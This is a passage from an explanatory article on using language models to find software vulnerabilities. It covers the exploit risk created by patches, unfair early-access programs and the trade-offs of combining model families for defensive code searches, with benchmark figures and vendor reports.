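Patches give attackers information. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or announcement, and argues that this makes simultaneous patching more important. An early-access program that produces thousands of patches therefore puts pressure on everyone who installs them slowly, including organizations outside the program.

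Selective access is also unfair to smaller projects, which have to wait for someone to search their code with the best model while companies in a program can search their own. Access to one strong model does not guarantee a thorough search, either. AISLE reports that its system found six minor vulnerabilities in the download tool curl after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. AISLE is a vendor reporting its own success, but curl's maintainers judged all six serious enough for a public CVE entry.

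### Mixing model families

A second model family helps defenders search for flaws as well as with checking. It can find some of the flaws that an attacker using another model would find, such as the 105 that GLM-5.3 missed.

In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of building exploits, Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 exploited nearly all the targets that the other models did. A defender who already uses a leading model may therefore gain little from adding a weaker one for this kind of work. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study of finding flaws, however, several inexpensive models found as many as the expensive ones.

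The main drawback of an extra model is the work of checking its reports. GPT-5.6 Sol found 95 confirmed security flaws per run, with roughly 6 reports that were false or that the researchers couldn't confirm. Minimax-M3 found 69.5, with about 37 such reports. Each model also needs its own setup. The small model Gemma did better with a map of how the program's functions connect than with a good prompt alone, but GPT-5.5 and the other two models found fewer flaws with the map.

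A defender can't know which model an attacker will use but can make a reasonable guess, because the NCSC found that attackers favor cheap open models and resold commercial ones. Defenders can run the same open models on their own code, often for a few dollars, and spend more on a leading model from another family to find the flaws those models miss.
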